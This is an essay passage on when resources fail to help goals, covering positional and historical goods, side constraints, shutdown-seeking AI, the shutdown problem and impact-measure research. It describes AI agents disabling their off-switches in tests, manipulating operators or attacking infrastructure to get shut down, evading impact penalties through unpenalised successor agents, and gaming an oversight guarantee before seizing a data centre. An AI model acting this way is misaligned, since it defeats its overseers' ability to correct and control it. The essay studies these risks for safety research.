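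Steward, Macis and colleagues (2026), in *Incentives and prosocial discomfort*, asked 31 people whether they would accept a mild electric shock in return for a donation to charity. In some rounds they also offered participants money for themselves. Larger personal payments led people to accept more shocks, but also reduced their attention to the charity and made the size of the donation matter less to them. A $2 payment sometimes had no effect.

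The evidence suggests that payment can crowd out people's own motivation, especially when the payment is small and they already care about the task. This seldom cancels the effect of a large payment. For the theorem prover, offering a few dollars may therefore be worse than offering nothing. A mathematician might check a proof as a favour, or for $500, but feel insulted by an offer of $5. An agent that understood this could pay properly or ask for a favour. If it could check the proof by computer, it would avoid the problem, because crowding out depends on human motives.

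### Things that nobody can supply

Money cannot increase the supply of some goods. Experts accept only about 35 paintings as the work of the seventeenth-century Dutch artist Johannes Vermeer, and most belong to museums. A rich collector might persuade an owner to sell one but could not commission another.

Resources have no value for a goal that would require changing the past. An agent that wants to be the first to climb Everest has no chance of success, however many resources it has, because others have already climbed it.

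Time can be in short supply too. Frederick Brooks pointed out in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that having a baby takes nine months, however many women are assigned to the job. The same applies to a calculation in which each step needs the result of the one before. Suppose that the theorem prover can divide 90% of its calculation among many chips but has to do the other 10% on a single chip. Even with unlimited chips, that 10% takes as long as before, so the whole calculation runs at most ten times faster. Near that limit, another thousand ordinary chips would barely help, and the theorem prover would need a faster chip or a better method.

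When a good is unavailable, a capable agent can sometimes make a substitute. An eighteen-year-old whisky takes eighteen years to make, but a good enough chemist might reproduce its taste in an afternoon. That would satisfy a buyer who wants the taste, but not one who wants whisky that has actually been aged for eighteen years.

### The forged medal

Suppose three agents each say they want an Olympic gold medal. The first wants the object, perhaps because it likes the design. The second wants people to believe it won a race. The third wants to have won the race fairly.

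A skilled forger could make an atom-for-atom copy of a medal. The copy would satisfy an agent that wants the object. It would also satisfy an agent that wants to be admired, as long as nobody checked the records, and with enough resources that agent could forge the records too. But the copy is useless to an agent that wants to have won, because it doesn't have the history of an earned medal.

The first agent's goal is about an *outcome*, the state of the world at the end, while the third agent's is about *history*, how that state came about. Very capable agents have a large advantage with outcomes because they can make a thing directly when nobody will sell it to them. With a historical goal, many of these shortcuts produce something that looks right but doesn't have the required history.

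Some things are much harder to buy than others because people care how they came about. A kidney from a laboratory is as good as a donated one, because patients want a working kidney and rarely care where it came from. A forged verdict won't satisfy somebody who wants a jury to have found her innocent. Someone who wants a friend wants the affection to have developed without bribery, and perhaps without manipulation.

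Many human goals depend partly on how a result comes about. The philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked, such as the experience of writing a great novel. He thought most of us would refuse to plug in for life, partly because we want to do things and not only feel as though we had done them. Robert Elliot, in *Faking Nature* (1982), compared a landscape that a mining company has perfectly restored to a forged painting. Someone who values wild places might therefore gain nothing from a company's power to rebuild them.

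Money still has some use for such goals. The runner can spend it on coaches, shoes, good food and time to train, all within the rules. This helps her prepare, but it can't buy the victory she wants. If she bribes the judges, she gets the medal but can no longer earn it.

Nonhuman agents can also have historical goals, which depend on how an outcome comes about. A student who asks an AI system to help him learn to write essays does not want it to write them for him, and a system that shares his aim has no use for more finished essays. But outcomes are easier to specify than histories. If a paperclip maker's instructions mention only the number of paperclips, then bought, stolen and home-made ones all count equally.

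This also fits the earlier disagreement about random desires. When Gallow let his agent Sia care about how she reached an outcome, the general advantage of resources largely disappeared. Real people's goals can also depend on how an outcome comes about, but they are much less demanding than Sia's. The runner cares whether she won fairly but not which shop sold her the shoes, so she has plenty of uses for money.

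### Goods that depend on rank

Money also can't change the fact that only one runner can come first. A *positional good* is one whose value to its holder depends on how much of it others have. The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the idea in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). He argued that a growing economy can give everyone a better car, but not a top job or a house in a quiet spot that few people have discovered. Competing for such goods can leave everyone no better off, as when people at the front of a crowd stand on tiptoe, those behind have to do the same, and nobody sees any better.

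Sometimes people want the rank itself, as a chess player may want to be world champion. In other cases, they want something ordinary, and rank decides who gets it. The economist Robert Frank (2005) writes that even the worst famines in early societies left some food, which went to people who had more resources than their neighbours. Survival became a competition because the supply of food was fixed. AI companies compete for scarce memory chips in the same way.

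Frank thinks people who cared about rank were more likely to survive famines, which might explain why we care about it now. His explanation is plausible but hard to test. It would not apply to an AI system, which has no such ancestors, though a system could acquire a similar concern from its training or instructions.

To measure how much people care about rank, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 students and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two imaginary worlds, in a survey published in 1998. In the first, they would earn $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000. In the second, they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. Prices were the same in both, so the second world offered twice the purchasing power. About half chose the first.

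How much people cared about rank depended on the good. Asked to choose between two weeks of holiday when others had one and four weeks when others had eight, only about a fifth chose the two weeks. People cared most about rank for things like physical attractiveness and praise from a supervisor. In a 2005 follow-up, summarized in the blog post *Mea Culpa*, health and safety were among the goods for which rank mattered least.

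These were hypothetical choices by people at one university, and the answers about income are hard to interpret. Someone who chooses $50,000 may enjoy being richer than the neighbours, or may reason that the richest people get the best houses and school places even if ordinary prices stay the same. But the answers varied between goods, which suggests that most people have some goals that depend on rank and others, such as a longer holiday, that don't.

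### When everyone gets richer

Suppose that several people want the only house on a beach. The richest can pay $300,000 and the next richest $250,000, so the richest gets it for a little over $250,000. If everyone's wealth triples, the same person still gets the house, but for a little over $750,000.

The second-richest person is in one way further from the goal than before, because matching the richest bidder would now take another $150,000 instead of another $50,000. By contrast, if someone who wants a $10,000 roof repair triples her wealth and the price stays the same, she is more likely to have enough, and once she does, she can stop saving. With a positional goal, other people's gains raise the amount that each person needs.

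Each bidder therefore has a reason to gather more, even though they can't all succeed by doing so. A second example shows how this can leave everybody worse off. Two equally good students compete for one college place, worth 50 to each. Tutoring costs 10, and a tutored student will beat an untutored one.

| | The other has no tutoring | The other has tutoring |
|---|---|---|
| No tutoring | 25 | 0 |
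| Tutoring | 40 | 15 |

The table gives the student's expected gain. Tutoring is the better choice whatever the other student does, so both pay for it. Each then has the same even chance as before and is 10 poorer. If more advanced tutoring becomes available for another 10, the same reasoning applies, and each student's expected gain falls to 5. Giving both families more money would only let them keep buying more tutoring.

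In *Are Positional Externalities Different?*, Frank argues more generally that competition for rank does real harm to others, as pollution does. He proposes a similar remedy, a charge on the spending that causes the harm. Here, a tax of 20 would raise the price of tutoring to 30. Tutoring would raise a student's expected gain by only 25, so neither student would buy it, and each would again have an expected gain of 25. The tax works because the students care about their order, which doesn't change when both spend less.

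Cosmetic surgery may work the same way. According to Harvard Magazine, Solnick suggests that if attractiveness is positional, people who have surgery raise the standard for everyone else. Her colleague Hemenway wonders whether surgery would make people happier even if it improved everyone's looks, since people seem to want to look better than others.

The claim that money helps with almost any goal can be about one agent or about all of them, and the difference matters when a goal depends on rank. An agent that gets richer while its rivals stay the same has a better chance of outranking them, but if they all get equally richer, no one's chances improve. The first case is more useful for predicting whether agents will gather resources, because it is the choice each agent faces, while the second is more useful for predicting whether a richer world will satisfy its inhabitants.

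An agent competing for rank may sensibly give up if it is too far behind, and may have no reason to hurry if it is safely ahead. In the survey that Solnick presented more than a decade after the first, Americans seemed to want to be "just ahead of the Joneses", according to the University of Vermont. That goal requires only a little more than the neighbours have, though the neighbours may have the same goal.

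An agent whose goal depends on rank can also move up by making others poorer. This doesn't help an agent that only wants paperclips, unless the others are in its way. In the vending competition that Claude Opus 5 won, for example, a model in second place would have gained as much on the leader by making it lose $100 as by earning another $100, and making it lose the money might well have been easier.

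## Goals that gathering or using resources would defeat

Gathering or using resources can work against some goals, rather than just failing to help. A hermit who has vowed never to touch money breaks the vow by picking up a coin. A conservationist who wants a valley to stay wild makes it less wild by building a road for the rangers. An AI system whose only goal is to shut down delays its shutdown by starting a business.

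The hermit's goal limits what the hermit does. The conservationist wants to keep a valley in a state that building would spoil. The AI system's goal requires the system's activity to end. Resources are less useful to some of these agents than to others, and the conservationist may still want quite a lot of them.

### "I must not" and "as little as possible"

Robert Nozick introduced the term *side constraint* in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) for a limit on what an agent may do, as opposed to an outcome it tries to bring about. A side constraint rules out some ways of pursuing a goal, whatever the goal is.

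Nozick distinguished refusing to violate people's rights from wanting as few violations as possible. Suppose a crime has enraged a mob, and officials could prevent a riot by punishing a man they know is innocent. An official who wants as few violations as possible should punish him, because the riot would violate more people's rights. An official whose rule is "I must not punish the innocent" will refuse, even though more people will suffer.

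Someone who wants as little theft as possible has a use for police, cameras and a large budget, and perhaps for enough power to watch everybody, since almost anyone might steal. But a person whose rule is "I must not steal" can keep it by doing nothing, and needs no power over other people. The rule doesn't forbid earning money honestly, though, so a paperclip maker that follows it will still want money for wire.

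Designers could easily get such a rule wrong. If they tell an agent to minimize the number of thefts it commits over its lifetime, it might steal once today to avoid stealing five times next year. A side constraint against theft would also forbid today's theft.

A penalty also differs from a constraint because a large enough gain can outweigh it. Suppose an agent loses 100 points for each theft and gains one point for each paperclip. It won't steal to make 50 paperclips, but it will steal to make 101. Thorstad uses the phrase "rapid swamping" for an extreme case, in which an agent could value some achievable goal strongly enough to outweigh the harm of disempowering humanity. His own scruples about robbing banks fall between an absolute constraint and an easily outweighed penalty. He admits to bending them from time to time, but would not abandon them even for a great gain.

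A strict constraint that forbids any risk of breaking a rule would leave an agent able to do almost nothing, because almost any action has some tiny chance of breaking the rule by accident. If the designers let the agent ignore risks below one in a million, and it takes a million independent risks just under that size, it has about a 63% chance of breaking the rule at least once.

### Guard posts on wild land

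Suppose an agent wants 100 square kilometres of wild land to stay untouched, and outsiders would spoil 20 of them. The agent can build guard posts, but the posts spoil the land they stand on. If they cover *n* square kilometres, outsiders spoil only 20 ÷ (1 + *n*), so the total loss is

*n* + 20 ÷ (1 + *n*).

| Land under guard posts (km²) | Land that outsiders spoil (km²) | Total loss (km²) |
|---|---|---|
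| 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 10 | 11 |
| 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 9 | 2 | 11 |
| 19 | 1 | 20 |

The best plan is to cover about 3.5 square kilometres. Beyond that, each new post takes up more land than it saves, and an agent that covered 19 square kilometres would do no better than one that built nothing.

How much the agent should build depends on the threat. If outsiders would spoil *D* square kilometres, the best area for posts is √*D* − 1. That is about 8 square kilometres for a threat of 80, and none for a threat of 1 or less. The best area also depends on what the goal covers. If the steel for each square kilometre of posts comes from a mine that spoils another square kilometre of wild land elsewhere, and the agent cares about that land too, it should build on only about two square kilometres.

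An agent with a strict rule against building on the land uses no posts and loses 20 square kilometres. This leaves the land in a worse state than if the agent had broken its rule. Critics of side constraints have long asked why an agent should refuse to spoil a little wild land to save a lot, if spoiling it is bad. Defenders reply that agents are responsible for what they do themselves in a way that they aren't for what others do.

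Designers have a more practical reason to like the strict rule, because it doesn't rely on the agent's estimates. Suppose outsiders would really spoil 2 square kilometres, but the agent believes they would spoil all 100. It covers 9 square kilometres with guard posts, and 9.2 are lost instead of 2. An agent with the strict rule can't make this mistake.

The rule prevents only one use of money. The agent could still pay rangers to patrol on foot, buy the neighbouring farms or hire a lawyer.

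### Gathering, holding and spending

Spending money on construction harms the land, but keeping money in the bank does not. Other goals are harmed at a different stage.

Someone who wants the world to emit less carbon dioxide may work against her goal by earning money from an oil well or spending it on flights. But where a government caps emissions and sells permits, she can buy permits and leave them unused. As long as the government doesn't issue more to replace them, each one she buys prevents others from emitting a tonne. Unlike someone who only wants to live simply herself, she has a reason to get rich and buy permits, because her goal is about total emissions.

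An agent that wants wealth to be equal works against its goal while it holds more than others. Suppose ten people, including the agent, have $100 each, and the agent earns another $90. The group is now less equal, but the agent can fix this by sharing out the $90 so that everybody has $109. Influence is harder to share out. An agent that wants nobody to have much more say than anyone else might need a great deal of influence to enforce this, and would then have much more say than anyone else. It could promise to step down afterwards, but other people would have no good way to check the promise and some reason to resist.

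As with the guard posts, money helps someone live a quiet life up to a point, then gets in the way. Some money pays for a secluded house, but a fortune needs managing and attracts journalists and lawsuits.

In the cash and gift card example, an agent could always ignore a resource it didn't want. For goals like these, an unwanted resource is harmless only if the agent can get rid of it. An heir who wants a quiet life can give the fortune away, but a famous politician who wants the same can't easily stop being famous.

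### Agents that want to shut down

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, proposed developing AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. They argued that developers might be able to do this with reinforcement learning, and that it would avoid some of the dangerous effects of instrumental convergence. A system with this goal has no obvious use for wealth or for protection against its operators.

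They also argued that the goal would act as a trip wire. The operators would presumably have to keep the off-switch out of the system's reach, because otherwise it would switch itself off before doing any work. If the system later became able to get around the restrictions, it would use that ability to shut down, and the operators would learn how capable it was without suffering much harm.

The proposal faces a difficulty that Soares and colleagues raised in 2015. If only people can press the switch, the system has a reason to manipulate them into pressing it. Goldstein and Robinson argue that their approach can overcome this, but some critics still worry that the most efficient way for the system to get itself shut down would be to do something terrible. For example, if the operators will shut the system down with 95% probability if it finishes its task and 99% probability if it attacks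 a power station, an agent that cares only about shutdown will prefer the attack.

Defenders of giving an agent the goal of being switched off answer that any goal that depends on human behaviour gives an agent a reason to manipulate people. That is true, but most such goals give it a reason to look harmless, whereas wanting to be switched off can give it a reason to look dangerous. The operators could reduce this incentive by making ordinary work the agent's surest way to get switched off.

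The wording of the goal matters here, as it did for theft. A system that wants to be off now can achieve that in a moment. A system that wants to run as little as possible, ever, has a reason to gather enough power to keep people from restarting it or running its backups and copies. Even a system with the safer goal could do harm indirectly if it built another program without that goal to help it get its work done.

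In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) aims for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems suggesting that agents that meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing, even when they have to give something up to do so.

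It is hard to keep an agent neutral about being shut down. If continuing to run is worth 10 to the agent and shutting down is worth 9, it has a reason to stop its shutdown button from being pressed. If shutting down is worth 11, it has a reason to get the button pressed. It is neutral only if the two values are exactly equal, and a single new opportunity, such as a slightly better task tomorrow, is enough to make them unequal. An agent with either preference could use money to influence whoever controls the button.

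### How common are such goals?

Tarsney considers that an agent might dislike seeking power regardless of what the power would bring. He concedes that if such dislikes can be arbitrarily strong, no amount of power is sure to attract every agent. But someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals has no more reason to expect a dislike of power than a liking for it. The two possibilities balance, so the usefulness of power might still make agents more likely than not to seek it.

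Suppose, for illustration, that the usefulness of power adds 1 to an agent's score for seeking it, and that the agent's own liking or dislike for power adds or subtracts a random amount, drawn from a normal distribution with an average of zero. Agents seek power if their total is above zero. If the standard deviation is 2, about 69% of agents seek power. If it is 10, about 54% do. The usefulness of power still makes agents more likely than not to seek it, but it predicts less as their own attitudes get stronger.

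If training has given agents an average attitude of −3, with a standard deviation of 2, only about 16% seek power. No theorem about random goals can establish the average for real systems. Tarsney adds that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

Thorstad rejects arguments from shuffled goals and thinks training will make a large difference. He argues that a superintelligent agent needs much less than perfect training to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity.

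Thorstad himself discusses some examples that are awkward for his view. In one experiment, researchers trained a simple agent to open chests with keys. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests, because it had learned to value keys for their own sake rather than as a means to open chests. In another, an agent that had learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful chopped as fast as it could in new places and destroyed the forest.

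He replies that these were very simple systems, and that any current language model can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. This is persuasive about what models understand but less so about what motivates them, because a system can explain why something is wrong and still have learned to do it. Training can also push in either direction, as it did with the two Anthropic models in Andon Labs' business simulations. That is a good reason to doubt that trained systems have random goals, but not much reason to expect them to be averse to power.

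### Penalizing large effects

Researchers have tried to build in such an aversion. An *impact measure* penalizes an agent for changing the world more than its task requires. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced *attainable utility preservation*, one of the best-known impact measures.

The designers give the agent some extra goals, which need not have anything to do with its task. Before acting, the agent estimates how well it could pursue each extra goal after the action, and how well it could do so if it did nothing instead. If Q*ᵢ* is the best score it could get on extra goal *i*, its reward is

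task reward − λ × (sum of |Q*ᵢ*(action) − Q*ᵢ*(nothing)|) ÷ (sum of Q*ᵢ*(nothing)).

The weight λ sets how cautious the agent is. The absolute value bars mean that a gain in ability counts against the agent as much as a loss.

This penalty gives an agent that wants 32 paperclips a reason to buy a box of them instead of a paperclip factory. Suppose the agent has three extra goals and could score 10 on each by doing nothing. The box costs a little money and lowers each score to 9.9, a total change of 0.3, or 1% of 30. The factory raises the first two scores to 16 and 13 and leaves the third at 10, a total change of 9, or 30%. If either purchase earns a task reward of 1, and the penalty is the percentage change multiplied by λ = 0.67, the box scores about 0.99 and the factory about 0.8.

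Turner and colleagues tested the idea in five small simulated worlds, where an agent moves around a grid for at most 20 steps. An ordinary learning agent pushed a crate irretrievably into a corner, bumped into a person, and disabled its own off-switch. An agent with the full penalty avoided all three and passed the other two tests. A version that penalized only losses of ability still disabled the switch, since staying on doesn't reduce what an agent can do.

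Five random extra goals were enough. This is a small piece of evidence for instrumental convergence, because the method works only if actions that affect random goals also affect the goals people care about. In Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, a single random goal prevented many side effects in larger simulated worlds. The method has the same weakness as the claim it relies on, because the agent can collect a resource without a penalty if it is useful only for goals unlike any on the list, as a gift card might be.

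The penalty can also miss effects that take time. A version of the agent that learned by trial and error, with no model of its world, disabled the off-switch. Its penalty compared disabling the switch now with doing nothing for one step, after which the agent could still disable the switch. This gave a penalty of 1, while a comparison with an actual shutdown would have given 250. The agents that passed the test planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of their world, which no agent has outside a simulation.

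### What counts as doing nothing

An impact measure has to compare the world with some baseline. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, Naiff and Goel (2023) find problems with each obvious choice.

If the agent's effects are measured against the world as it was when the agent started, the agent has a reason to stop anyone else from changing it. The limit on the agent's own effects then becomes a goal of keeping the world unchanged, which could justify building any number of guard posts. In one of Turner and colleagues' tests, an agent with this baseline stopped a pallet that it should have left alone.

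If the comparison is with a world where the agent never acted, the agent has a reason to undo its own good work. Another test rewarded the agent for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. With this baseline, it took the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break.

Turner and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing from that moment on, which avoids both problems. But a self-driving car that does nothing on a bend will crash, so inaction isn't always a safe standard.

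An impact measure also has to specify which changes matter. Naiff and Goel repeat an example in which an AI system calculates that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Measured by mass displaced, killing everybody would be trivial by comparison. Only human values make the deaths matter more, so an impact measure can't avoid values. Naiff and Goel hope it can rely less on them, because people who disagree about whether an invasion is good still agree that it is a big event.

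A capable agent might also get around the measure. If the penalty covers only increases in its own abilities, the agent can build a second agent without the penalty, or persuade a person to act for it. It could also come to believe a convenient model of the world in which its actions have little effect.

Setting λ is also difficult. In Turner and colleagues' tests, an agent with λ above 1 never finished its task, because finishing would end its ability to pursue any of the extra goals, and the penalty for that was larger than the reward for the task. Naiff and Goel describe starting with a very high value and lowering it until the agent becomes useful. This is safe only if the agent becomes useful before it becomes harmful, and if people can recognize harm that may appear years later.

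### Recent successors

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five goals in order of priority: defer to people, keep its off-switch working, tell the truth, avoid large effects, and do its task. He proves that, in a broad class of situations, no single reward can produce an agent that accepts shutdown, neither resists nor seeks it, builds successors that also accept it, and otherwise does its job.

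The ranking comes close to a set of side constraints. Nayebi gives the higher goals such large weights that no success at the task can outweigh them. This works because he also limits how much the task can be worth. If the task can be worth anything from −1 to 1, and the smallest effect the designers want to rule out lowers the caution score by 0.01, caution needs more than 200 times the weight of the task. With no limit on the task's value, a large enough success would outweigh the higher goals, whatever finite weights they had.

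In Nayebi's single-step model, the agent always waits for a person before acting, so its usefulness depends on someone being available and attentive. He also proves that no general method can determine whether an agent that attackers have modified will ever break the rules, although it is possible to check its behaviour over a limited period.

Today's agents mostly act by calling software tools, and some are bad at recognizing when to hold back. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports tests in which it was unclear which contact a user meant, and none of the trained agents learned to ask.

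*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the extra goals with scores from several overseers, which can be smaller AI models, and adjusts λ as the agent works. If the target is one violation in 20 actions, λ rises by 19 units after each violation and falls by one after each harmless action. In their tests on software repair and text-based games, the violation rate stayed close to the target.

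But their guarantee applies to the long-run average, and it relies on someone noticing each violation. An agent that behaved well 19 times and then took control of its operator's data centre could still meet the target exactly.
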